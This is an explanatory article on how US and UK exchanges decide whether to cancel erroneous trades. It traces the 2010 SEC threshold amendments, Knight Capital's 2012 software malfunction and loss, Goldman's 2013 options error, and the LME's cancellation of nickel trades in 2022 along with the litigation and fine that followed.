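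In September 2010 the SEC approved a fixed line of 30% for future events involving 20 or more securities. If the exchanges had used it on 6 May, they would have cancelled another 4,340 ETF trades, whose sellers had lost between $20 million and $31 million by the same rough calculation. The other 17,321 trades, with losses of between 10% and 30%, would still have stood.

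## Why did Knight Capital have to keep almost all of its mistaken trades?

Knight Capital, one of the largest US stockbrokers and market makers, traded about 397 million shares by mistake on the morning of 1 August 2012. The NYSE cancelled some of the trades in six stocks and let the rest stand. The trades cost Knight about $458 million, and it needed a rescue to survive the following week. The exchanges had rewritten their rules two years earlier, after the Flash Crash, and the new rules made an error across many stocks harder to undo than an error in one.

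### The amendments of 10 September 2010

Twelve exchanges filed the amendments in June 2010, six weeks after the Flash Crash. The SEC approved them on 10 September, together with a similar change to FINRA's rule. The amendments began as a pilot due to end that December, but the exchanges extended it. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2012) records an extension of the NYSE's version to 4 February 2013, so that version was still in force when Knight's software failed.

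The exchanges had chosen the 60% threshold for the 6 May trades after the event. The amendments set thresholds in advance, which varied with the number of securities that had potentially erroneous trades within five minutes or less.

| Securities affected | Threshold in regular hours | Reference price |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than five | 10%, 5% or 3%, depending on the stock's price | Usually the last sale |
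| Five to 19 | 10% | Usually the last sale |
| 20 or more | 30% | A price from before the event, chosen by the exchanges together |

When an event involved five or more securities, the exchanges now had to review the trades on their own initiative and cancel every trade at or beyond the threshold. They could no longer raise the threshold, as they had on 6 May, or consider the "additional factors" in the 2009 rule, such as recent news or a stock's usual volatility. Officers could still consider those factors when an event involved fewer than five securities.

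A separate provision covered the new circuit breakers, which the SEC had approved in June 2010. These paused trading in an S&P 500 stock if its price moved 10% or more within five minutes, but some trades could still execute before every venue stopped. The exchanges would compare those trades with the price that had triggered the pause and apply the ordinary 10%, 5% or 3% threshold. The pauses did not operate at the beginning and end of the trading day, so the thresholds in the table applied then.

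In large events, the exchanges could still choose the reference price and how long a period to review. Two of the nine comment letters to the SEC argued that this would leave the process arbitrary. BATS conceded that traders would not always know in advance whether a trade would stand, but defended the flexibility, arguing that the last sale is sometimes a poor measure of a stock's value. The broker Newedge wanted "no-bust" zones, price ranges within which a trade would always stand.

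The 2009 rule had let an officer cancel trades below the normal threshold during a system disruption or malfunction, but it was unclear whose system had to fail. The amendments required the malfunction to be in an exchange's own system, which was the change that mattered most to a firm with faulty software. If a member's program went wrong, the exchange had to apply the same thresholds as for any other trade. The exchanges also deleted the phrase "extraordinary market conditions or other circumstances", which had been another ground for cancelling trades below the threshold.

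When the SEC explained the thresholds, it described cancellation as an extreme step, suitable only when a price is so far from the market that the parties should have realised it might be a mistake. This supports focusing on price and ignoring the cause of an error. A trader who sells a stock at $40.50 when the last sale was at $40 has no reason to suspect that the buyer is a malfunctioning program.

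### From 19 securities to 20

The jump from 10% to 30% gave firms an incentive to increase the number of securities involved in an event. Suppose a sudden fall produces bad trades in 19 securities, and one firm has bought shares in all of them at 20% below their reference prices. With a threshold of 10%, the exchanges will cancel all its purchases. If a twentieth security has a bad trade within the same five minutes, the threshold rises to 30% and the firm keeps everything it bought. The firm might therefore try to cause that twentieth bad trade itself.

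The Investment Company Institute, a trade association for investment funds, raised this possibility in its comment letter. It gave the example of someone manipulating a 21st security to push a 20-security event past the cutoff, although the rule the SEC approved puts the cutoff at the 20th. The SEC replied that it would pursue illegal manipulation vigorously and would work with the exchanges during the pilot to see whether the thresholds encouraged bad behaviour. But the cutoff remained, and it could also hurt a firm whose error happened to spread to one more stock.

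Knight had also commented on the rules through its general counsel, Leonard Amoruso. In June 2010 he told an advisory committee to the SEC and CFTC about the problems on 6 May, and the SEC cited his statement as an example of reports that unclear rules had added to the confusion. In July he wrote to the SEC in favour of a "principles-based approach" rather than numerical thresholds, particularly for thinly traded stocks and for prices that had moved on news. An officer applying principles might have treated Knight more generously in 2012, but could also have decided that the firm should bear the cost of its own mistake.

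### How one server produced four million trades

Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares in 2011 and 2012. It used an automated router called SMARS to send customers' orders to exchanges and other venues, often in smaller pieces. Knight called the incoming order a parent order and the pieces child orders. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, SMARS might send ten child orders for 100 shares each, and it was supposed to stop once the customer had all 1,000.

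The fullest account of the malfunction is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. SMARS still contained the code for a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter that added up the shares already traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code without testing whether Power Peg still worked. If activated, Power Peg would now keep sending orders indefinitely.

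In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new NYSE program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg. The code reused an old flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, which had once switched Power Peg on. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the eight servers that ran SMARS, but a technician missed one. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it. The flag activated the new code on seven servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

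Knight had a chance to catch the mistake before the market opened. Between about 8:01 and 9:30 a.m. on 1 August, some early orders caused an internal system to send a group of staff 97 emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When regular trading began, the eighth server sent child orders continuously for every parent order it received. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but SMARS did not receive that information. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 19,000 per order. The SEC's press release (2013) gives four million as the number of orders SMARS sent, but the legal order uses that figure for completed trades and refers only to "millions" of orders.

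The NYSE's chief executive told investors that the exchange had contacted Knight within minutes of the opening bell (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012, *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch*). Senior staff at Knight had also seen a large position building in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to any control that could stop the orders. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions had come from.

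Knight's technology staff then tried to fix the problem while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and orders arriving at those servers then activated Power Peg there as well. Trading volume on the NYSE peaked at 9:58 at six times its recent average and was nearly back to normal by 10:15.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, without arranging to borrow them as short-selling rules required.

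### The six stocks

The NYSE reviewed trading in about 140 stocks according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*, or 148 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012). That afternoon it announced that it would cancel trades in six of them. According to the exchange's notice, part of which appears in HPPR's *Sharp Swings In Stocks Renew Concerns About Computer Trading* (2012), it would cancel trades made between 9:30 and 10:15 a.m. at prices at least 30% above or below that day's opening price.

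That matches the rule for events in 20 or more securities. The exchanges could choose a reference price from before the disputed trades, and the opening price was a natural choice because the event began at the opening bell. The last sale before each trade would often have been another of Knight's mistaken trades.

Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange* (2012) gives the price at which cancellation began for each security. The opening prices below are calculated from those cut-offs.

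| Security | Trades cancelled at | Approximate opening price |
|---|---|---|
| Wizzard Software | $4.68 or more | $3.60 |
| China Cord Blood | $3.22 or more | $2.48 |
| American Reprographics | $5.71 or more | $4.39 |
| Quicksilver Resources | $5.91 or more | $4.55 |
| E-House (China) | $3.30 or less | $4.71 |
| Reaves Utility Income Fund | $0.0497 or less | $0.07 |

Press reports list the last item as the Reaves fund itself, but Mondo Visione gives its symbol as "UTG RT". That symbol and the price of a few cents suggest that the cancelled trades were in rights to buy new shares in the fund.

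Wizzard had the most dramatic price move, from a close of $3.50 the day before to a high of $14.76. Sales to Knight at that high were cancelled, but other trades in Wizzard were not. A purchase at $4.60, for example, stood because it was only about 28% above the opening price.

All six securities had opened below $5. The NYSE cancelled no trades in General Electric, Citigroup or Ford, which were also affected. Even a large number of orders tends to move the price of such big companies' shares less, because many people are ready to trade them. So Knight could build up a very large position in one of these stocks at prices that looked fairly normal.

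According to *The Knight Fiasco* (Pisani, 2012), the exchange also said that "no additional symbols will be considered for review". Pisani, a financial journalist, thought the exchange was simply applying a carefully written definition that only six stocks met. Knight also could not use the exception for malfunctions. The Los Angeles Times reported that the NYSE said it believed its own systems and circuit breakers had operated normally.

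### A wider error and a stricter test

Harley-Davidson's case shows how the number of stocks affected the outcome. The Washington Daily News' *Glitch causes big swings in dozens of stocks* says its shares "rose" 12%, but gives prices that fell from $43.23 to $37.84. The clothing retailer Abercrombie & Fitch went from $33.80 to $36.75, according to the same report. The table compares these two stocks with Wizzard under the three thresholds, using the previous day's closing price as a rough reference price.

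| Trade | Distance from previous close | If only this stock had been affected | In an event of five to 19 securities | In an event of 20 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abercrombie & Fitch at $36.75 | 8.7% above | Eligible (threshold 5%) | Stands | Stands |
| Harley-Davidson at $37.84 | 12.5% below | Eligible (threshold 5%) | Cancelled | Stands |
| Wizzard Software at $14.76 | 322% above | Eligible (threshold 10%) | Cancelled | Cancelled |

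If Knight's software had malfunctioned in Harley-Davidson alone, Knight could have asked the exchange to cancel any sale at about $41 or less. Because the error spread over more than 140 stocks, it could do so only for sales at about $30 or less. Even with only one stock affected, the exchange might not have granted the request, because an officer could consider additional factors and would have needed a reference price from before Knight's orders began to push the stock down.

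Several other well-known stocks were in the same position. Goodyear and Pandora rose by more than 10%, Manitowoc gained 14% and Level 3 Communications fell 15%, according to Bloomberg figures in the HPPR report. None of these moves reached 30%, but the threshold for a single stock never exceeded 10% in regular hours, so trades at the extremes could have qualified for cancellation if each stock had been the only one affected.

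According to the SEC's order, Knight made more than 20% of the trades by volume in 75 of the 154 stocks and contributed to a price move of more than 5% in each. In 37 of those, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of the volume. A threshold of 10% might therefore have led to cancellations in dozens of stocks, although the SEC does not say how many trades took place at the most extreme prices.

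Even that would probably have left Knight with a large loss. Its unwanted positions, including both shares bought and shares sold short, were worth about $6.65 billion, and its $458 million loss was about 7% of that. This is an average across trades that varied widely, and it depends partly on what Knight paid to get out of its positions. Still, it suggests that much of the damage came from trades at prices only moderately different from the market. Suppose Knight bought a million shares at $41 and could later sell them for only $40. It would lose $1 million, but the purchase price would be just 2.5% too high, below every threshold the exchanges had used since 2009.

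Knight's basic mistake was one of quantity, since its customers had placed 212 small orders and SMARS traded far more shares than they wanted. Like the customer who ordered 10,000 shares by mistake, Knight could get relief only for trades at prices far enough from the market. Its mistake was enormous, but it was spread across so many stocks that most of their prices stayed well within the 30% threshold.

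The argument for a stricter test when an error affects more stocks was weaker in Knight's case. On 6 May 2010, a low threshold would have cancelled many deliberate sales in a falling market, but on 1 August 2012 the overall market hardly moved. The S&P 500 lost a little more than four points and quickly recovered, and by 12:45 p.m. the Dow was up about 0.25%. Knight also publicly identified the problem as its own the same day.

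The rule applied to Knight's trades did not distinguish between a market-wide panic and one firm's broken program. Under the 2009 rule's 10% threshold for one firm's errors in five or more securities, the NYSE could have cancelled more of Knight's trades. But it could also have chosen a threshold as high as the 60% used on 6 May, and then it would have cancelled even fewer than it did.

### The appeal to the SEC

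Knight wanted more trades cancelled and asked the SEC for help. An Associated Press report in the Lincoln Daily News (2012) says the firm sought an exemption without success, and credits the *Wall Street Journal* with the story. Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial* (2012), a post by a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, summarises the same *Journal* article, so the two are not independent confirmations. But Tom Joyce, Knight's chief executive, said on television that he respected the SEC's decision, though he would have liked "more flexibility" because the trades were plainly a mistake. His remarks make it hard to doubt that Knight asked and the SEC refused.

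The date of the request is less certain. The Associated Press places it on the weekend of 4 and 5 August. The trades were not due to settle until Monday 6 August, so they could in principle still be cancelled. But by then Knight had closed its positions, so cancelling its purchases would have left it owing shares to the people who had since bought them. The exchange's normal deadline for ruling, the morning of 2 August, had also passed. Perhaps Knight made its request earlier in the week and the Associated Press gave the date when the news came out. Better Markets wrote on Sunday 5 August that the *Journal* had "just posted" its article.

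Mary Schapiro, still the SEC's chair, defended the result as evidence that the new rules worked. In a statement that the law firm CMS reported in *SEC* (2012), she called the event "unacceptable" but said that "clearly defined rules guided the exchanges in determining which trades could be broken", which gave the market certainty. She also credited the circuit breakers with halting trading in some individual stocks.

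She later told a meeting of SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, that the important message was that the SEC had refused to go beyond the existing rules, as Financial Planning reported in *Schapiro*. She said she saw no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's technology mistakes.

Joyce was right that the trades were errors in the ordinary sense, since neither Knight nor its customers had meant to make them. But Schapiro's argument was about the people who had traded with Knight all morning at prices that mostly looked reasonable. They could tell from the published thresholds which of those trades would stand. Granting an exemption afterwards would have made those thresholds unreliable and repeated the kind of improvised decision the SEC had criticised in 2010.

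Some uncertainty remained because the exchanges still chose the reference price. Nobody trading at 9:35 could have known that the NYSE would use the opening price and review trades made up to 10:15. But traders did know that the threshold would be 30% if enough stocks were involved.

### How Knight got out of its positions

Since the exchange would not cancel the trades, Knight had to sell the shares it had bought and buy back those it had sold short. On 2 August it announced that it had traded out of the entire position, at a loss of about $440 million before tax. Popper (2012) gives the loss as about $10 million for each minute of the malfunction.

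Goldman Sachs helped by agreeing to buy the accumulated shares at a discount, according to people briefed on the matter whom Silver-Greenberg and colleagues interviewed. Selling quickly normally requires a discount, because a buyer who takes on billions of dollars of shares at once risks a fall in their value before it can resell them. Knight might have received better prices by selling the shares slowly, but it had too little capital left to take that risk safely.

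Later figures for the loss were slightly higher. In its results for the third quarter of 2012, Knight Capital reported $461.1 million in pre-tax losses from the malfunction and related costs, which is close to the SEC's figure of "over $460 million". The trading loss made up $457.6 million of that total, according to WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results*.

The loss also threatened Knight's remaining business, because a broker needs customers who trust it to complete their trades and other firms willing to trade with it. Several large customers sent their orders elsewhere. Knight Capital (2012) said in a notice to shareholders that the resulting shortage of cash would have threatened its ability to operate if it had not acted immediately. Emergency financing kept it open on Friday 3 August, and its executives spent the weekend looking for investors.

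Knight turned down a $500 million loan from Citadel, a hedge fund and competitor that would have received a minority stake, according to unnamed sources in Financial Advisor's *Knight in Good Standing With Clearinghouses, Joyce Says*. Instead, Knight raised $400 million on Monday 6 August from a group led by the investment bank Jefferies. The group also included the private equity firm Blackstone, the brokers TD Ameritrade and Stifel Financial, and Getco, another automated trading firm.

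In return, the investors received preferred stock that they could convert into about 267 million ordinary shares, which works out at roughly $1.50 a share. Knight's shares had closed at $4.05 on the Friday. A company normally needs its shareholders' approval to sell so much of itself, but the NYSE let Knight go ahead without it because the firm said its survival was at stake. Existing shareholders lost about 70% of their equity in Knight, according to Financial Planning.

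Getco also temporarily took over Knight's market-making duties on the NYSE, which Knight was due to resume on 13 August. In July 2013 Getco combined with Knight's parent company to form KCG Holdings.

### The penalty

In October 2013, Knight settled with the SEC, agreeing to pay $12 million, about 2.6% of its loss, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. This was the SEC's first case under its market access rule, which it had adopted in November 2010, two months after approving the amendments on cancelled trades. The rule requires brokers to have controls that stop orders from reaching the market if they are erroneous, duplicate, or would take the firm beyond its financial limits. Because exchanges could no longer lower the threshold for cancelling trades when a member's systems malfunctioned, these controls had become a firm's main protection against its own software.

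The SEC found that some of the missing controls were simple. A review by a second technician could have caught the old code still on one server. SMARS also had no adequate check comparing the orders it sent with those it had received. Such a check should quickly have revealed the problem.

Knight had received a warning less than a year earlier. In October 2011 it tested its systems with artificial data over a weekend, and one of its trading desks accidentally kept using the data when the market opened on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million on the automated prices the desk posted. The firm restricted that system to market hours, changed it to stop posting prices after a trade, and added a check of the test data to its recovery procedures. It did not consider whether its other systems had adequate protection against erroneous orders.

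## Who pays when a trade is cancelled, and who pays when it is not?

If a mistaken trade stands, whoever made the mistake pays for it. If an exchange cancels the trade, the other side gives up its gain, and it can also lose money if it has already made further trades assuming it owned the shares. The exchange rarely pays, because US and British law protect it from most claims for damages.

### A dealer with half a trade

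Suppose a stock trading at $40 falls suddenly. A dealer, a firm that buys shares to resell them, buys 1,000 shares at $15 from an investor with a stop-loss order. A minute later, as the price recovers, the dealer sells the shares to someone else at $35 and expects to keep a profit of $20,000.

After the close, the exchanges announce that they will cancel trades priced at least 60% below $40, using the same percentage as after the Flash Crash. The purchase at $15 was 62.5% below, so they cancel it. The sale at $35 was only 12.5% below, so it stands. The dealer must now deliver 1,000 shares that it doesn't have. If the stock is back at $40, it has to pay $40,000 for shares that it sold for $35,000. It loses $5,000 instead of gaining $20,000.

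This is a broken hedge. A hedge is a trade that protects its owner against a loss on another trade. Selling at $35 protected the dealer if the price fell again. When the exchanges cancelled the dealer's purchase, the sale became an unintended bet that the price would fall.

The table shows what each person gains or loses, with the shares valued at $40.

| | Investor who sold at $15 | Dealer | Buyer at $35 |
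|---|---|---|---|
| Both trades stand | −$25,000 | +$20,000 | +$5,000 |
| Only the purchase at $15 is cancelled | $0 | −$5,000 | +$5,000 |
| Both trades are cancelled | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Every row adds up to zero, so the exchanges can only decide who bears the loss. If they cancel only the purchase, the investor loses nothing, and the dealer pays for the gain of a buyer who had no part in the mistake. Cancelling both trades would be fairer to the dealer, but the buyer at $35 may have resold the shares too. The exchanges would then have to follow the shares from owner to owner and cancel trades made at ordinary prices.

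After the cancellation, the dealer's result is 1,000 × ($35 − the price of replacement shares). It loses $1,000 if it can buy at $36 and $15,000 if it has to pay $50. The dealer therefore needs to hear about the cancellation quickly, especially if other dealers in the same position are about to start buying. Newedge raised this with the SEC in 2010 and asked it to require exchanges to announce reviews and cancellations promptly and to everyone on equal terms. BATS replied that it already emailed its members under an established procedure, and the SEC did not add a requirement.

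### Why fear of cancellation keeps buyers away

During the Flash Crash, some firms' automated systems shut down when prices moved too far, and people at those firms had to decide whether to start trading again. They told CFTC and SEC staff that they had worried, among other things, that the exchanges would cancel trades and leave the firm "inadvertently long or short on one side of the market" (final report, quoted in FOW). Some firms then widened the gap between their bids and offers, some offered to trade less, and some stopped bidding.

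It is hard to tell how much this worry contributed, because the same firms were also concerned that their price data might be wrong, that they were close to their loss or risk limits, and that their systems could not handle the volume. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Any of these concerns might have been enough to make them stop trading, and a firm that had abandoned the market had some reason to blame the exchanges' rules afterwards. The staffs still concluded that uncertainty about cancellations can make traders less willing to post bids and offers.

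A simple bet shows why it would. Suppose a dealer is thinking of buying a share at $15 and holding it. The price is equally likely to rebound to $40 or, if the company is in real trouble, to fall to $10. If every trade stands, the dealer can expect to gain:

½ × $25 − ½ × $5 = $10

Now suppose the exchange will cancel the purchase if the price rebounds, because $15 will then look like an error, but will let it stand if the fall turns out to be justified. The dealer makes nothing in the good case and still loses $5 in the bad one:

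½ × $0 − ½ × $5 = −$2.50

It shouldn't buy, even though its bid might have saved somebody from selling at one cent.

This is an extreme version, since the rules depended on how far a trade's price was from a reference price, not on whether the price later recovered. But something close to this happened on 6 May, when officials chose the threshold after the market had already rebounded. When only one stock was involved, an officer could also let a trade stand because news had justified the price.

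A threshold known in advance removes much of the problem. If the dealer knows that exchanges will cancel trades 30% or more below $40, it can bid $28.01 with some confidence. It still has no reason to bid $15, but a panicked seller is much better off if there are many bids just above $28. This seems to me a better argument for fixed thresholds than any argument about where to set them.

The trading firm Getco told the SEC in July 2010 that the uncertainty did the most harm when markets were volatile. Some firms would stop trading until they knew what they owned. Others would hedge positions they might not have, and their orders could make prices swing even more.

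### Should exchanges cancel trades at all?

Few people object to cancelling trades at one cent. A market maker whose stub quote buys a $40 share for a penny has taken almost no risk and done the seller no service, so it has little reason to complain about losing the windfall. A dealer that bid $15 for the share during a crash has a much stronger complaint, because it was willing to buy when other buyers had disappeared and could have lost most of the $15. A rule based only on distance from the market price can easily treat both trades the same way.

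Cancellation also protects small investors, who may not understand what a stop-loss order does in a crash. But it protects professionals too, such as the short sellers who sold at stub quotes on 6 May, and many of them presumably knew how to use a limit order.

A third reason to cancel is that a bad trade can hurt people who had no part in it. A firm that can't pay for its mistake may default on its other trades, and the firms it owes may then get into trouble. If an exchange cancels the trade before settlement, the firm no longer owes the money. But cancellation can't undo other traders' reactions to the false price, so it is better at stopping the spread of unpaid debts than the spread of panic.

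The main drawback of allowing cancellations is that nobody can be sure what they own until the time for cancelling has passed. Short deadlines reduce this uncertainty, but they also rule out relief for a firm that needs longer to understand its error. SIFMA asked the SEC in 2010 to let exchanges cancel trades after the normal deadlines in extraordinary circumstances. That could have helped Knight two years later, but everyone who had traded with Knight would have had to wait longer to learn whether their trades stood.

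Cancellation also creates moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when somebody else will bear the cost. Suppose a firm has a 5% chance each year of a software error that would cost it $100 million. Its expected loss is $5 million a year, so it should spend $1 million a year on a check that prevents the error. If it expects exchanges to cancel enough trades to remove 90% of the damage, its own expected loss falls to $500,000 a year, which is less than the check costs. The firms that traded with it bear the rest of the loss.

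In practice, exchanges rarely remove that much of the damage. Knight had to absorb nearly all of its loss, and a firm that relied on cancellation would be taking a serious risk. Never cancelling trades would also create moral hazard, because a firm could place absurd bids and offers across the market and wait for somebody to trade against them by mistake.

Wellington Management, an investment firm, concluded that exchanges should cancel trades only in extraordinary circumstances and should focus on preventing erroneous trades. I think that is right, but some bad trades will get through any filter, and somebody still has to decide what to do with them.

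### Changing the price instead

Four of the nine commenters on the 2010 amendments wanted exchanges to adjust bad trades instead of cancelling them. They were Getco, Newedge, Knight and the asset manager BlackRock. All four were worried about broken hedges.

In the dealer example, suppose the exchanges use a 30% threshold and change the price of the bad trade from $15 to $28, the price at that threshold. The dealer has then bought at $28 and sold at $35, so it makes $7,000. The investor loses $12,000 instead of $25,000. The dealer has the shares it needs to deliver, so nobody has to buy any in a hurry.

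Adjusting prices to the threshold would also remove an unfairness in the cancellation rules. Under a 30% rule, an investor who sells at $28.00 gets her shares back, while one who sells at $28.01 loses almost $12 a share. If the exchange instead moved every lower price up to $28, the two investors' sale prices would differ by only a cent.

If the exchange adjusted the purchase all the way to $40, the dealer would lose $5,000, as it would after a cancellation if it bought replacement shares at $40. With the adjustment, though, its loss would stay at $5,000 even if the stock rose to $50.

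But adjustment can force people into trades that they would have refused. A market maker with a stub quote for 5,000 shares at one cent expected to spend at most $50. If the trade were adjusted to $28 a share, it would owe $140,000, and if the stock stayed at $20, it would lose $40,000. An investor who would rather have her shares back doesn't get them either. The SEC didn't settle the question, but said it expected to keep working with the markets on better ways to resolve erroneous trades. Stock exchanges had already, in 2009, given up the power to adjust trades.

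### A range where every trade stands

Futures exchanges offered traders certainty in another way. The E-mini, the futures contract on the S&P 500, had a "no bust" range of six points in either direction, according to the CFTC and SEC staffs. With the index at roughly 1,100, that was about half of one percent. Trades inside the range stood, whatever had caused them, so a dealer could buy there and resell immediately without worrying that the purchase would be cancelled.

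The exchange combined the range with an automatic pause. Its system checked whether the latest price would trigger a run of stop-loss orders that could push prices outside the range. If so, it stopped trading for a few seconds to let other buyers or sellers arrive. The system paused the E-mini for five seconds on 6 May, and had paused trading several times during the financial crisis in autumn 2008.

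The range did not protect against a rapid fall made up of many small steps. FOW reports that the E-mini fell by about 5% in four and a half minutes on 6 May. Someone who sold at the bottom could have sold at a price that was normal at that second but terrible compared with prices a few minutes later.

The thresholds that the SEC approved for stocks had a similar effect for trades close to the market price, although the cutoffs were less certain because exchanges could sometimes choose the reference price afterwards. The automatic pause would have been harder for stock exchanges to copy. The E-mini trades on a single exchange, which can halt all trading in it, but a stock exchange that pauses alone may just send impatient sellers to other exchanges, as some people thought the NYSE had done on 6 May.

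### Goldman's one-dollar options

On 20 August 2013, a software configuration error at Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 unintended orders to options exchanges, all priced at $1. An option is a right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price before a certain date. According to the SEC's 2015 settlement with the firm, traders had traded about 1.5 million of these contracts with Goldman within minutes of the market opening. The exchanges cancelled many of the trades and adjusted the prices of others, and Goldman lost about $38 million. It also paid a $7 million penalty under the market access rule, which the SEC had earlier used against Knight.

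Goldman's loss was less than a tenth of Knight's a year earlier. The options exchanges had their own rules, but the difference was probably mainly due to price. One dollar was plainly wrong for many of the options, whereas most of Knight's trades were close to market prices. Neither firm's level of care affected which trades the exchanges could cancel.

The traders on the other side risked being left unhedged. A market maker that buys an option usually trades the underlying shares at the same time, so that its profit doesn't depend on which way the stock moves. If an exchange cancels the option trade, the market maker still has its position in the shares. If the exchange adjusts the price instead, the market maker makes less money but keeps its hedge. This may be why options exchanges kept the power to adjust prices.

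### The nickel trades of 8 March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME), the leading market for industrial metals, cancelled about $12 billion of nickel trades in March 2022, according to Reuters' *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit* (2024). The buyers and sellers had meant to trade at those prices, but the LME cancelled the trades because it feared several of its members could not pay what they would owe.

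The London Metal Exchange's main nickel contract is for delivery in three months. By early 2022, several companies had large short positions in nickel, which would lose money if the price rose. One was Tsingshan, a Chinese company that uses nickel and had built up a position through private deals outside the exchange. After Russia invaded Ukraine, traders feared shortages and the price went up. In what is known as a short squeeze, short sellers began buying nickel to limit their losses, which raised the price further and put pressure on other short sellers.

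On Monday 7 March the price rose by 69%, nearly five times the largest one-day move in the previous 20 years. It closed at $48,078 a tonne. The next morning it peaked at $101,365 at 6:08. The LME stopped trading in nickel at 8:15. Just after noon it announced that it would cancel every trade made since midnight. The Court of Appeal's *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2024) gives the fullest account of these decisions.

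The danger came from margin, the deposits that members make in case they fail to pay. The LME's clearing house, LME Clear, stands between buyers and sellers, as NSCC does for US stocks. If a member has sold 1,000 tonnes at $48,000 a tonne and the price rises to $80,000, it has lost $32 million, and LME Clear needs a deposit large enough to cover that loss. With nickel at about $80,000, LME Clear calculated that members would have to provide another $19.75 billion by 9 a.m. The previous day's margin calls were about $7 billion, already a record, and three members had been late with the first payment.

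LME staff expected at least five members to default. Matthew Chamberlain, the exchange's chief executive, thought four more were at risk. When a member defaults, LME Clear takes over its positions and has to buy nickel to close any short ones. Those purchases raise the price, which increases the margin other members owe and can make them default too. Adrian Farnham, who ran LME Clear, said this could be described as a "death spiral".

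Chamberlain, Farnham and at least 23 other executives met at 9 a.m. to consider four options.

| Option | The executives' reasoning |
|---|---|
| Let the trades stand and base margin on their prices | Members would owe about $19.75 billion, and several would probably default |
| Let the trades stand and base margin on the previous day's close | Members would owe only about $570 million, but LME Clear would hold too little to cover defaults on trades at up to $100,000 a tonne |
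| Let the trades stand at adjusted prices | This would hold people to contracts that they might never have agreed to |
| Cancel the trades | This would remove the new debts and return the market to its position at Monday's close |

Nobody at the meeting thought it was possible to say exactly when trading had stopped being orderly, so Chamberlain cancelled every trade after Monday's close of $48,078, which he considered the last good state. This included early-morning trades at prices not very far above the close. A cutoff 30% above the close, as in the US rule for large events in stocks, would have left trades below about $62,500 in place.

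The hedge fund Elliott said the cancellation cost it about $456 million in profit. The trading firm Jane Street put its loss at about $15 million, according to The Independent's *US hedge fund loses £360m legal challenge against London Metal Exchange*. In 2021 Elliott had begun buying options that let it buy nickel for $23,000 to $27,000 a tonne, and on 8 March it sold nickel at several times those prices. The LME cancelled only the sales. Like the dealer with 1,000 shares, Elliott lost one half of a profitable pair of trades, but its risk afterwards was that the price would fall.

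Cancelling the trades benefited those on the other side. Companies that had bought nickel at $80,000 or more to get out of short positions no longer had to pay, and members with short positions avoided the margin calls. Elliott argued that the LME had used its power improperly to protect its own members. The court found instead that the LME had acted for the market as a whole. The LME could reasonably have acted for that purpose even though Elliott bore much of the cost.

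### The courts and the fine

Elliott and Jane Street took the LME to court. Jane Street said, "Market participants should have confidence that trades entered in good faith are respected" (Tobin and Desai, 2023, *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*). Both firms lost in November 2023, and only Elliott appealed.

The LME's rules let it cancel trades where it "considers it appropriate". The LME and Elliott agreed that this meant only in exceptional cases, as the underlying legislation requires, but Elliott argued that the power applied only when an exchange's own systems had malfunctioned. The Court of Appeal replied that the regulation Elliott relied on covered trading by algorithms, whereas Elliott had made its trades through brokers, away from the electronic market. The judges also thought it would be odd if a power meant for emergencies could not be used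 in most of them.

Elliott's complaint about fairness was harder to dismiss. The LME gave Elliott no formal chance to argue against the cancellation, while worried members were telephoning Chamberlain. Elliott said at least one urged him to cancel. The Court of Appeal accepted that judges, not the exchange, decide what procedure is fair. But it found that a meeting open to everyone affected would have taken most of the day, and that traders would probably not have wanted to reveal their positions to competitors. Meanwhile, the same members were still trading other metals, which could have spread the damage. The LME had also warned at 8:15 that it might reverse the trades, nearly four hours before it did.

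Elliott could not claim ordinary damages, because British law protects exchanges from such claims over their regulatory work unless they act in bad faith or breach human rights law. It therefore argued that the LME had taken away its property. According to Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide*, the Court of Appeal agreed that Elliott's agreements were property, but said they had always been subject to the LME's power to cancel them, so using that power did not infringe Elliott's rights. The Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in January 2025, and three other groups of claimants then dropped their cases, according to the LME's *Judicial review* page.

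Two months later, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the LME £9.2 million, its first penalty against a UK exchange. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) shows how the exchange contributed to the crisis. The LME had price bands that automatically rejected orders too far from the market. Fairly junior staff in Hong Kong suspended the bands at about 4:49 a.m. on 8 March, when nickel was at $60,000, because they were blocking trades that people meant to make. The price rose by another $41,000 in the next 79 minutes.

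The staff had learned to treat the bands as a defence against typing errors and faulty programs. Nobody had trained them to recognise that deliberate trades could also make a market disorderly, or told them to call a senior manager if nickel kept rising. Chamberlain did not know about the suspension when he cancelled the trades, and senior managers found out only on about 9 March. The Court of Appeal thought that knowing would not have changed his decision, since the market was in crisis whatever the cause.

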